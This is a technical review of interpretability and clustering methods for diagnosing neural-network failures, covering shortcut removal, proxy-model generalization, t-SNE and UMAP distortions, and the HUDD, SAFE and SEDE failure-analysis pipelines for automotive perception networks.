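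Chormai and colleagues also used DRSA to remove a shortcut. VGG16 was known to rely on watermarks in Chinese characters to recognise cartons. One of four subspaces for the carton class responded to the watermark. When a random image with the watermark was compared with a random image without it, this subspace had higher relevance for the watermarked image about 91% of the time. The best group found by clustering ordinary heatmaps reached 84%.

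When this subspace's relevance exceeded its average over training images of cartons, they then subtracted the excess from the "carton" score. The test used images of cartons and four classes that VGG16 confuses with them, such as crates and envelopes. Adding watermarks to a quarter of the images without cartons cut accuracy from about 82% to 76%. The subtraction recovered 3.6 percentage points, and retraining the last layer on watermarked images recovered 4.8. DRSA needed no artificially watermarked images and no labels showing which training images had the watermark. However, a person had to recognise the watermark in the heatmaps, and here people already knew to look for it.

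*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a more direct method, Class Artifact Compensation, for engineers who have examples of the shortcut. The method finds a direction associated with the shortcut and projects all activations onto the space at right angles to it. Later layers then cannot use that direction to tell the classes apart. One variant projects the shortcut out of every input and needs no retraining. Another adds it to every input and needs retraining, because the network would otherwise misclassify inputs that originally lacked it.

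### Proxy models on unfamiliar inputs

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether proxies that match a network on familiar inputs also match it on new ones. The researchers trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. To choose the right type, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The training set had 200,000 sequences. The test sets contained familiar patterns of opening and closing with different bracket types, unfamiliar patterns, and deeper nesting than in training.

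The network had two layers, with one attention head in each. An attention head gives every position a query vector and a key vector, and a position draws most on the positions whose keys best match its query. In the second layer, which finds the matching bracket, these vectors had 32 dimensions. Friedman and colleagues simplified this layer in three ways:

- Reduction: project the keys and queries onto the top k directions of an SVD computed from 1,000 training sequences.
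- Clustering: replace each key and query with the nearest of a fixed number of cluster centres, computed from the same sequences.
- One-hot attention: give all the attention to the position with the best match. This uses no data.

The original network was perfect on familiar patterns, almost perfect on unfamiliar ones, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting. With only four dimensions, the reduced proxy made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns but differed considerably on unfamiliar ones. Clustering produced a similar gap. Even with eight dimensions, the proxy did poorly at some depths just beyond the training range, such as 11 and 12, where the original succeeded, so someone relying on these proxies would have underestimated how well the network generalizes.

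The proxy with one-hot attention erred in the opposite direction. It closely matched the original network on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. This error is worse for a safety assessment because the proxy would pass cases that the network fails.

The reduced vectors kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost some of the detail needed to tell one depth from another. The proxies therefore tended to pick a bracket whose depth was off by an even number of levels. Plots of the deeper sequences suggested that the network may use extra directions for depths that were absent from training, and an SVD of shallower sequences would drop those directions.

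Friedman and colleagues repeated the reduction with four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the simplified model matched the original's correct predictions. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, though deeper nesting within Java made no discernible difference. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same piece of code. When they reduced one head from 64 to 16 dimensions, agreement on these words was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. This head appeared to copy earlier text, a task that depends on exact matches. The gap was smaller for whitespace and keywords, which the network can often predict from nearby characters.

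In a third task, translating simple instructions into commands, there was no gap between the proxies and the original networks on new combinations with a familiar verb, but there was a small, consistent gap on longer sequences. All these networks were small, and each test simplified only one component. Friedman and colleagues expect that simplifying a whole chain of components could cause larger errors.

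### Why variance is a poor guide to importance

Computing the SVD from more varied data might close some of these gaps, but Friedman and colleagues point out that a feature can matter for new inputs and still account for little variance. In *Representation biases*, for example, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that learned to compute an easy, linear feature of its input and a hard, highly non-linear one, and got both right on all held-out data. In its last hidden layer, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. The network used both features in the same way to produce its outputs, but a plot of the top principal components grouped the inputs by the easy feature and showed no clear sign of the hard one.

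Simple features take up more of the variance in a network's activations than hard ones, partly because networks tend to learn them first, and features learned first take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A non-linear feature can also be computed in several ways that are not equivalent, which spreads its variance over more directions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reports the original experiments, also found that features more common in the training data take up more variance. A rare fault could therefore be hard to see in a PCA plot even if the network handles it correctly.

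PCA has also done poorly at finding individual concepts in language models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it ranked below most alternatives in recent benchmarks, both for detecting concepts and for steering a model's behaviour, although it did better than sparse autoencoders in some tests of locating where a model stores information. The survey attributes the weakness partly to PCA requiring its components to be at right angles, since the features a network uses may overlap. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) still recommends PCA as a first step for suggesting hypotheses and as a baseline for comparison with more elaborate methods.

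Such hypotheses need testing on inputs that were not used to form them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish an explanation's accuracy on the data used to build it from its success on data unavailable at the time, and treat the latter as one of the most important grounds for choosing between explanations. *Position* (2026) recommends controlled changes that preserve the supposed mechanism but break competing shortcuts. For the braking networks, a suitable test would be to cover one sensor at a time and compare the proxy's braking score with the network's.

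## Two-dimensional maps of activations: t-SNE and UMAP

A plot of the first two principal components can leave out almost all of the variance in the data. For example, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, used a language model to turn 485,900 paragraphs from Simple English Wikipedia into vectors of 768 numbers. The first two components held less than 7% of the variance, and the plot showed little clear structure. Two other methods, t-SNE and UMAP, arranged the same paragraphs into clusters on recognisable topics, such as video games and mathematics. Both methods draw one dot per input and are designed to keep similar inputs next to each other rather than to reproduce distances.

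### How t-SNE places the dots

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, starts from the activation vectors x₁, …, xₙ of n inputs. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the calculation:

1. For each input i, give every other input j the weight p(j|i) = exp(−‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xₖ − xᵢ‖²/2σᵢ²), where k runs over all inputs except i. These weights add up to 1.
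2. Choose each σᵢ so that the weights have a set perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count. If m neighbours share the weight equally, the perplexity is m.
3. Combine the two directions into pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j))/2n.
4. Give each pair of dots yᵢ and yⱼ in the plane a weight qᵢⱼ proportional to 1/(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²), scaled so that all these weights add up to 1.
5. Move the dots to reduce the loss, Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ).

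The loss is high when neighbours, which have a large pᵢⱼ, lie far apart in the plane. For inputs in different clusters, pᵢⱼ is close to 0, so their term adds almost nothing to the loss, however far apart they are. But the q weights have a fixed total, so moving such pairs apart leaves more weight for the neighbours. This spreads the clusters out but does not determine the distances between them.

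The software moves the dots by gradient descent. It begins with a phase called early exaggeration, which multiplies the p weights by a constant to pull neighbours into clumps. Many arrangements are local minima of the loss, so the result depends on the starting positions. Modern software therefore often starts from an informative arrangement, such as the first two principal components, instead of a random one.

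A high perplexity can attach rare cases to common ones. Five of the 1,000 radar and camera recordings from the previous section had a muddy lens. Each has only four others like it, so σᵢ has to grow until ordinary recordings receive about a quarter of the weight at a perplexity of 30, and about a third at a perplexity of 50.

### How UMAP differs

*UMAP* (2018) introduced uniform manifold approximation and projection, which treats the data as a graph of neighbours:

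1. Find the k nearest neighbours of each input i.
2. Give each neighbour j the weight exp(−max(0, dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ)/σᵢ), where dᵢⱼ is its distance from i and ρᵢ is the smallest nonzero distance from i to a neighbour. Choose σᵢ so that the k weights add up to log₂ k.
3. If the weights in the two directions are s and t, combine them into w = s + t − st.
4. Give each pair of dots in the plane the weight v = 1/(1 + a‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²ᵇ), where a and b are constants.
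5. Move the dots to reduce Σ [w log(w/v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − v))].

The w term pulls neighbours together and the (1 − w) term pushes other pairs apart. Pushing every pair apart would take too long, so the software picks a few random dots to push away at each step. It usually starts from a layout computed from the graph's eigenvectors, which makes the results more stable.

A small k shows fine detail but tends to break the data into many pieces, while a large k shows the broad shape and averages out the detail. The min-dist setting determines a and b, which control how closely the dots can pack together. *UMAP* calls min-dist an essentially aesthetic parameter. De Bodt and colleagues explain that UMAP's attraction is stronger than t-SNE's, which makes its clusters more compact. A tight cluster may therefore reflect the method and its settings more than the data.

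### Clusters, gaps and outliers

In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the data. Bergam and colleagues showed that the converse is false, so well-separated clusters in the map do not imply well-separated clusters in the data. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies both the numerator and denominator of p(j|i) by exp(−C/2σᵢ²). This factor cancels, so the weights and the map stay the same.

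If all distances are 1 within clusters and 10 between them, adding 9,900 to every squared distance changes the distances to about 99.5 and 100. The clusters almost disappear from the data, but t-SNE draws exactly the same map. Bergam and colleagues altered a real dataset of 2,638 cells in this way. They also produced very different maps from sets of 200 almost equidistant points, whose squared distances differed by at most 1%. The points in many high-dimensional datasets are close to equidistant.

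t-SNE can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points in two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at their mean. The new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the clusters disappeared from the map. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) gives further examples. In some of them, maps with a lower loss showed the clusters less clearly, so running the optimisation for longer would not help.

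UMAP has similar problems. It produced nearly the same clusters for the cell data and the impostor, though in different positions, but adding a single point damaged the map less than with t-SNE. The paper *UMAP* warns that the method can find structure in noise, especially in small samples.

Both methods hide outliers because of how they weight neighbours. In t-SNE, the weights p(j|i) of point i's neighbours add up to 1 even if all of them are far away. UMAP gives the nearest neighbour a weight of 1 at any distance. Both methods therefore pull an outlier towards the rest of the data as strongly as an ordinary point. For large datasets, Bergam and colleagues prove that a converged t-SNE map cannot separate one point from the others by more than about 3.3 times the others' diameter (or 3.3 units, if the diameter is below 1). In practice, the separation seldom exceeded 0.2 diameters. On 5,050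 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the rest, while principal component analysis kept most of them apart.

A better layout algorithm could not remove all of these errors. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) proved in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* that, for most possible patterns of neighbours among n points, keeping neighbours close and other points far apart takes a number of dimensions that grows with log n. But the theorem counts every pattern equally, and a trained network's activations are not a random pattern, so it does not show how badly a particular map is distorted.

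| On the map | What it indicates about the activations |
|---|---|
| Two dots in the same cluster | The inputs are probably similar, and often of the same class |
| Size of a cluster | Little, because each input has its own σᵢ, which evens out dense and sparse groups |
| Gap between clusters | Little, because strong and weak separation can give the same gap |
| Position along an axis | Nothing, because rotating the map does not change the loss |
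| No isolated dots | Little, because the layout pulls outliers in |

### Measuring the distortion

Four common measures compare a map with the original vectors:

- Neighbour recall is the share of each input's k nearest neighbours that are still among its k nearest on the map.
- Trustworthiness falls when the map creates false neighbours.
- Continuity falls when the map separates true neighbours.
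- The correlation of distances compares the distances between all pairs before and after.

Trustworthiness is

1 − 2/[nk(2n − 3k − 1)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i, j) − k),

where j runs over the false neighbours of i, and r(i, j) is the rank of j when the inputs are sorted by their original distance from i. Continuity uses the same formula with the map and the original space swapped. Both equal 1 when the map keeps every set of k neighbours.

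For example, five images might have one activation each: A = 0, B = 1, C = 3, D = 7 and E = 20. A map moves the outlier E to 4.5, between C and D, and leaves the others in place. The table gives the results for k = 1.

| Image | Nearest originally | Nearest on the map | Original rank of the map neighbour | Map rank of the original neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | 1 | 1 |
| B | A | A | 1 | 1 |
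| C | B | E | 4 | 2 |
| D | C | E | 4 | 2 |
| E | D | C | 2 | 2 |

Two of the five images keep their nearest neighbour, so the recall is 0.4. The other three have new neighbours in the map, whose original ranks exceed k by 3, 3 and 1. The factor in front of the sum is 1/15, so the trustworthiness is 1 − 7/15 = 0.53. The continuity is 1 − 3/15 = 0.8. The correlation of distances is 0.06, but it would be 1 without E.

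In a map of 10,000 images, a single misplaced outlier would hardly change any of these averages. An engineer looking for rare faults should therefore compute the scores for each image separately.

### The dispute in single-cell biology

Biologists use these maps to display cells according to the activity of thousands of genes. Chari and Pachter (2023) argued in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* that the distortions make the maps counterproductive even for exploring data. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the original data, using the Jaccard distance, which is 1 when two sets have nothing in common. The average distance was consistently above 0.7, so on average fewer than 14 of the 30 neighbours were the same. When they ranked cell types by their distance from one another on the map, the correlation with the ranking in the original data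 was at most 0.4. In groups of cells that were originally about equally far apart, the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance grew by a factor of 4 to 200.

They also trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. The elephant preserved the original data's distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not try to preserve. They instead used each cell's 10 nearest neighbours on the map to predict its type. The predictions were over 90% accurate for t-SNE and UMAP, but below 62% for the elephant and for a plot of two principal components. Neighbour recall was above 15% for t-SNE and UMAP and below 5% for the other two, though no method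 reached 40%.

The two sides' figures on neighbours are compatible, because a cell's neighbours on the map are mostly different cells from its original neighbours but tend to be of the same type. Similarly, a map of a pedestrian detector's activations might group pedestrians correctly without reliably showing which pedestrians the network represents alike.

Lause and colleagues also used the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points are to their own group than to the nearest other group. The score was much higher on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the original data, which they took as a sign that the original distances are too noisy to be worth preserving. But t-SNE can draw strong gaps between weak clusters, so the higher score does not show that the separation is real. The cell types also came from clustering the same data, which could favour methods that show clusters. Lause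 and colleagues checked for this bias using simulated data with known classes and reached the same conclusions.

Both sides agree that the maps distort distances and should not be used for quantitative analysis. They disagree about using maps to find hypotheses, which Lause and colleagues endorse as long as researchers then test the hypotheses on the original data with other methods. De Bodt and 20 co-authors, including Kobak, take the same view. Across four datasets, they found that t-SNE preserved local structure best, while principal component analysis and a method designed to preserve distances preserved global structure best.

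Newer tools help users find the distorted parts of a map. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents a software package called `distortions`. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* presents a statistical test that can also guide the choice of settings such as perplexity. Both tools come from single-cell biology.

### Checking a map of a perception network

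Suppose engineers map a pedestrian detector's activations for 10,000 test images and colour the dots by class. Any pattern they notice could be an artefact of the layout, so they have to check it against the original activations.

| Pattern on the map | How the layout could cause it | Check in the original space |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians and cyclists overlap | Two dimensions are too few to separate them | How many of each image's nearest neighbours share its class |
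| Night images form an island | The method exaggerates a weak difference | Distances within the group compared with distances to other groups |
| No image stands apart | The method pulls outliers in | Each image's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour |
| An area is empty | Dots in different clusters repel each other | Distances from new recordings to the nearest training images |

An empty area on the map is not reliable evidence of a missing driving situation, because a situation that nobody recorded may not leave one. To find gaps in coverage, the engineers have to compare the recordings with the list of operating conditions, then measure how far recordings of the rarer conditions lie from the training data.

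The map is also a poor way to detect unfamiliar inputs. Standard t-SNE doesn't learn a formula for adding new points to an existing map. UMAP software can add them, but when Chari and Pachter added uniformly distributed random points to a map of cells, the points formed a structure resembling the cell data. An image unlike anything in training could similarly land inside a familiar cluster.

The choice of settings also affects the map. Chari and Pachter found that changing the number of neighbours from 5 to 50 could make a cell population seem to exist under one experimental condition but not another, or remove the difference. Offert recommends representing a network's internal states with many images rather than one. For maps, this would mean varying the starting positions and the perplexity.

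If the night images do form a separate group in the original activations, the network represents them differently from the day images, but it may still detect pedestrians equally well in both. The engineers can check this by comparing the detection rates for night and day images.

### Explaining a cluster by its input features

A cluster has no label, so someone has to work out what its inputs have in common. They can colour the dots by one feature at a time, but this is practical only for a few features. *ExClus* (Vankwikelberge, Kang and colleagues, 2021) automates this by looking for features whose values in a cluster differ most from those in the whole dataset. For camera images, single pixels would make poor explanations, but engineers could use recorded conditions such as rain or speed.

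The method measures the difference in bits of information. If it rains in 90% of a cluster's recordings and 10% of all recordings, the rain feature provides

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.9) ≈ 2.5 bits

per recording. If it rains in 10% of both, it provides none. The score for a set of clusters is the total information divided by α + mᵝ, where m is the number of statistics shown to the user and α and β are settings. A yes-or-no feature needs one statistic, its frequency, and a numerical feature needs two, its mean and standard deviation.

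To keep the clusters coherent on the map, the algorithm first builds a tree by repeatedly merging nearby groups of dots. It then starts with all the data in one cluster and splits off one branch at a time, choosing the split and features that give the highest score. The algorithm doesn't undo earlier splits, so the result may not be the best possible. Vankwikelberge and colleagues report that small changes to α and β can alter the clusters abruptly.

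The method computes its statistics from the original features, so the map's distorted distances do not affect them directly, although the choice of clusters still depends on the layout. It treats the features as independent, so rain and moving windscreen wipers would count as two separate pieces of information. A feature shared by a cluster's inputs may not be what the network responded to. If all the rainy recordings came from one town, the cluster might reflect the town's buildings instead. Comparing the activations for rainy and dry recordings from the same streets would help distinguish between the two explanations.

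## Grouping failures by their relevance patterns

A heatmap explains one decision, but a test set can contain thousands of wrong ones. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that labels most female doctors as nurses because its training set is badly imbalanced. An engineer could discover this by noticing that the misclassified doctors have long hair, but only after looking through many images. Clustering automatically groups decisions with similar relevance scores, and a person then inspects a few images from each group.

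Clustering the raw inputs can give misleading groups. For example, the either-sensor braking network might have braked needlessly many times, sometimes because of a false radar echo, with readings (1, 0), and sometimes because of a false camera detection, with readings (0, 1). If the network also receives the outside temperature, which doesn't affect its output, clusters of the raw inputs might separate summer from winter, because the temperature varies far more than the sensor readings. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients assigns scores of (1, 0, 0) to the radar, camera and temperature for the false echoes, and (0, 1, 0) for the false detections. Clustering these scores separates the two faults regardless of season.

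### Spectral relevance analysis

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The method works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of one class, using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).
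2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size.
3. Build a graph that links each heatmap to the ones most similar to it.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix, L = D − W, where W holds the similarities and the diagonal matrix D holds their row sums.
5. Look for a jump in the sorted eigenvalues, which suggests the number of clusters, and assign the heatmaps to that many clusters.

Each group of heatmaps with no links to the rest adds one eigenvalue of 0, and weak links raise these eigenvalues only slightly. For example, suppose that heatmaps A and B have a similarity of 1, as do C and D, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.05. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.2, 2.1 and 2.1. The jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two clusters. The eigenvector for 0.2 is (1, 1, −1, −1), whose signs show which heatmaps belong together.

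Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the method to an older type of image classifier (not a neural network) trained on a standard collection of photographs. In one cluster of horse pictures, the relevance was on a source tag, a small line of text that appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. This suggested that the classifier was using the tag to identify horses, and the researchers confirmed it by editing pictures. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the picture "horse".

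SpRAy can find such shortcuts because it analyzes correct predictions as well as errors. The tag helped the classifier get the right answer, so a search restricted to errors could have missed it.

Models trained without labels can also learn shortcuts. In *Explainable AI Reveals Clever Hans Effects in Unsupervised Learning Models*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025) found them in popular models that represent images or detect anomalies. One medical model rated chest X-rays as similar partly because of text annotations on the scans. Any classifier that uses such a model's output can inherit the shortcut. The researchers found that performance dropped when the data changed in plausible ways.

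### HUDD, from failures to clusters

Fahmy and colleagues developed HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs, or deep neural networks) with IEE, a company that makes sensing systems for car interiors. HUDD clusters only the inputs on which a network fails. A root-cause cluster is a cluster of images on which the network seems to fail for the same reason.

The first step is to run the network on a labelled test set and collect the images it gets wrong. A failure that never occurs in the test set therefore cannot appear in any cluster.

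HUDD then uses LRP to compute a heatmap for every internal layer and every failure. In AlexNet, the image classifier used in most of the experiments, the heatmap of one convolutional layer contains 43,264 scores. HUDD rescales each layer's scores to between 0 and 1 and measures the Euclidean distance between the heatmaps of every pair of images. For 5,371 failures, it computes about 14.4 million distances per layer.

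Failures with the same relevance scores at the input can have different scores at internal layers. The both-sensors network fails to brake when mud covers the lens, at (1, 0), and when the radar is dead, at (0, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives both sensors a score of 0 in both failures. The network computes r − ReLU(r − c). When the lens is muddy, the direct radar connection contributes 1 and the ReLU contributes −1, but when the radar is dead, both contribute 0. HUDD's version of LRP would not show this difference, because it distributes the output score, which is 0 here, and uses only positive weights. The problem is less serious in a classifier, where the wrongly chosen class has a score to distribute.

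The next step is hierarchical clustering. Every image starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters. To decide when to stop, HUDD computes

(1/K) × Σⱼ (nⱼ/n) × dⱼ,

where K is the number of clusters, nⱼ is the number of images in cluster j, n is the total number of images and dⱼ is the average distance between images in the cluster. It plots this value against K and picks the point after which more clusters bring little improvement. After doing this for every layer, it keeps the layer with the lowest value.

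The formula favours layers with many clusters. The sum is already a weighted average distance, so dividing it by K makes the value smaller when there are more clusters. If the average distance is 0.3 in every cluster, the value is 0.03 for 10 clusters and 0.015 for 20, although the clusters are equally tight. HUDD therefore may not select the layer with the most coherent clusters.

Engineers then look at a few images from each cluster and decide what they have in common. For a network that classifies the direction of a driver's gaze into eight classes, Fahmy and colleagues describe clusters with three kinds of problem:

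- The pupil was barely visible, in some cases because the simulator had produced an unlikely face position.
- The gaze was close to the boundary between two classes.
- The eye was looking straight ahead, a direction for which the network had no class.

More training images may help a network classify gazes near a boundary between classes, but not gazes for which it has no class. The clusters can therefore save engineers from retraining a network that needs different output classes. They can also reveal rare problems that barely affect average accuracy. For example, the gaze network was right on 95.95% of its test images, but few of the test images showed heads turned fully to one side.

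### SAFE, clustering without heatmaps

HUDD needs access to the network's internals and an LRP rule for each type of layer, which a company that buys a finished network may not have. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) replaces the heatmaps with features from a different network. Its method, SAFE, passes each failure image through a VGG16 network trained on a large collection of everyday photographs and extracts 512 features, which principal component analysis reduces to 256.

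SAFE groups the reduced features with DBSCAN, which finds dense regions. A point is a core point if at least a set number of points lie within a distance ε of it. Core points within ε of one another belong to the same cluster, along with any other points within ε of them. The rest count as noise. Unlike the algorithm in HUDD, DBSCAN can find long or curved clusters, and it does not have to assign every failure to a cluster.

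SAFE sets ε by sorting the images' distances to their nearest neighbours and finding where the distances start to rise sharply. It then tries several values for the minimum number of points and keeps the one that gives the best-separated clusters. This choice can affect whether rare failures form a cluster. Attaoui and colleagues show ten images of an eye in an unusual position, which form a cluster if the minimum is 10 or less and are treated as noise if it is higher. They consider a higher value unlikely in practice.

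The change greatly reduces computation. For the gaze network's pool of retraining images, extracting features took about 3 minutes and 74 megabytes, compared with 65 minutes and 79 gigabytes for heatmaps. But SAFE uses the network under test only to identify which images fail. It then clusters those images by the similarity of their VGG16 features, without checking whether their shared appearance influenced the error.

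### Do the clusters correspond to causes?

To test this without relying on anyone's opinion, both studies used simulated faces and eyes, for which the simulator records settings such as the head angle. The researchers listed unsafe values of these settings in advance, such as the angles that separate two gaze classes. They counted a cluster as explanatory if, for at least one listed setting, the setting's variance within the cluster was less than half its variance over all failures and its average in the cluster was close to an unsafe value. They also measured coverage, the share of unsafe values that at least one cluster matched.

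| | Gaze direction | Eye closure | Head pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the network | 95.95% | 88.03% | 44.07% |
| Clusters, HUDD | 16 | 14 | 17 |
| Clusters, SAFE | 25 | 26 | 24 |
| Explanatory clusters, HUDD | 86% | 57% | 88% |
| Explanatory clusters, SAFE | 86% | 100% | 90% |
| Unsafe values covered, HUDD | 71% | 50% | 60% |
| Unsafe values covered, SAFE | 92% | 64% | 80% |

The SAFE figures are medians over ten runs, each with a newly trained network. HUDD ran only once per network because its distances took so long to compute. (For eye closure, Attaoui and colleagues give SAFE's coverage as 64% in one place and 65% in another.)

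SAFE covered two or three more unsafe values in each of the three cases, out of only 14 for gaze, 14 for eye closure and 10 for head pose. For eye closure, the values that SAFE missed were gaze angles, which matter little to a network that decides whether an eye is open. Both methods covered all the values for eye openness and for the distance between pupil and eyelid. SAFE's perfect score for explanatory clusters in this case may also be partly due to its larger number of clusters, since clusters of about 15 images each are more likely to be uniform.

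The test for closeness was lenient. An average counted as close if it was within a quarter of the distance between neighbouring unsafe values. For gaze, these values are 45° apart, so any average within 11.25° of one qualified, and half of all possible angles are that close. Also requiring reduced variance makes a chance match less likely but does not rule it out.

The test could also reject useful clusters. Two of HUDD's head-pose clusters failed it because their images had no listed setting in common. When the researchers looked at the images, they saw white teeth, which did not appear in any training image. Nobody had listed teeth as a hazard, so this is the kind of discovery clustering is meant to allow. However, the researchers did not cover the teeth to see whether the network's answers changed.

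A person still has to name the cause of the failures in each cluster. Attaoui and colleagues gave 19 PhD students random images from SAFE's clusters and a checklist of possible causes. The students chose correctly 89% of the time with five images, 84% with ten and 74% with fifteen, though the differences were not statistically significant. Inspecting five images from each of HUDD's 16 gaze clusters means looking at 80 images instead of 5,371. Choosing from a checklist is easier than thinking of a cause unaided, so engineers facing an unfamiliar fault may do worse. The study also reports that experts at IEE, including safety engineers, said in several meetings that the results were useful, but it does not measure how much time the method saved them.

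### Retraining on similar images

Both methods also use the clusters to choose new training images. Engineers supply a large pool of unlabelled images. HUDD assigns each one to the cluster that contains the most similar failure, and SAFE assigns it to the cluster with the nearest core point. The number selected is 30% of the size of the test set multiplied by the network's error rate. HUDD divides this number among the clusters in proportion to their size and selects the closest matches (481 of 4,700 images for head pose). Engineers label only these. HUDD then duplicates images from small clusters until all clusters have equal weight, so that rare causes also influence the training. Finally, it retrains the network on the old and new images.

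The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of networks retrained on randomly chosen images from the same pool.

| Network | Original | Random images | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% | 96.74% |
| Eye closure | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% | 96.29% |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 66.30% | 68.13% | 69.58% |
| Face landmarks | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% | 79.17% |
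| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% | 93.47% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 97.14% |

Most of the improvement comes from having more images. For face landmarks, adding randomly selected images raised accuracy by 29 percentage points, and selecting them with SAFE instead raised it by another 5. For traffic signs and eyeglasses, the two networks that used real photographs, SAFE's advantage over random selection was less than 1 point. The comparison also favours the clustering methods, because they selected images similar to the failures in the test set and the researchers then measured accuracy on the same test set. A fresh test set would show whether the advantage extends to other images.

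### Ninety-nine pipelines

HUDD and SAFE differ in their features, their reduction and their clustering algorithm, so comparing them does not show which choice matters. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, therefore tested every combination of the following:

- Eleven sets of features: four pretrained networks, each with and without further training on the task; a network trained to compress and rebuild the images; LRP heatmaps of the input; and heatmaps of the layer chosen by HUDD.
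- Three kinds of reduction: none, principal component analysis with 10 components, and UMAP with two dimensions.
- Three clustering algorithms: K-means, DBSCAN and HDBSCAN, a variant of DBSCAN that allows clusters of different densities.

Two of the six networks used real dashcam images, one to predict the steering angle and the other to predict the positions of cars. To create failures with known causes, the researchers took images that a network handled correctly and altered them until it failed. They added blur, noise or darkness, shrank the picture, or inserted an object such as a face mask or a hand. They then mixed these failures with ordinary ones.

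A cluster's purity is the share of its images that have its most common alteration. For example, a cluster of 18 blurred images and 2 dark ones has a purity of 90%. An alteration counts as covered if it accounts for at least 90% of the images in some cluster, so this cluster covers blur.

The best results came from pretrained networks without further training, combined with UMAP and DBSCAN. The table gives averages for three such pipelines. The last two columns cover alterations that made up less than 18% of the failures, and come from a second experiment that varied how common each alteration was.

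| Source of features | Purity | Coverage | Purity, less common | Coverage, less common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 94.3% | 96.7% | 94% | 85% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.9% | 93.3% | 87% | 71% |
| Inception-V3 | 90.7% | 100% | 91% | 82% |

When K-means replaced DBSCAN in the pipeline with VGG16 and UMAP, purity for the less common alterations fell to 70% and coverage to 46%. K-means tends to make clusters of similar size, so it spreads a small group of failures over several larger clusters. Even the best pipeline missed 15% of the less common alterations, and a dangerous fault in normal driving could account for much less than 18% of failures.

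Pipelines that used heatmaps or the compression network had a median purity of 65%, compared with 80% for pretrained networks without further training. Attaoui and colleagues suggest that heatmaps cannot represent a fault that affects the whole image. If one blurred face has a shadow on the mouth and another has a shadow on the eyes, the network may respond to different regions, so the heatmaps will differ. The test measures how well pipelines group images by visible alterations, which pretrained networks are good at recognising. It doesn't measure whether they separate two ways in which blur causes errors, so the result doesn't show that heatmaps are worse at explaining errors in general.

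UMAP's maps exaggerate the gaps between groups, which here helps DBSCAN to separate groups that really do have different causes. UMAP can also create groups out of noise, but the test would often fail to detect this, because the researchers excluded clusters that contained no altered images. Splitting a group also does not lower purity. If blurred images fell into ten clusters, each could still be 100% pure, but the engineer would have to inspect all ten.

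### SEDE, from clusters to rules

A person who looks at a cluster may see only part of the cause. The images might all show a head turned to the left, for example, when the network fails only if the light also comes from a certain angle. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, address this with SEDE, which describes each cluster by a rule about simulator settings. It starts with HUDD's clusters of real failure images and runs three searches for each cluster:

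1. Find simulator settings that produce images belonging to the cluster and differing from one another as much as possible.
2. Find settings that produce images that belong to the cluster and also make the network fail.
3. Find settings that produce similar images on which the network succeeds.
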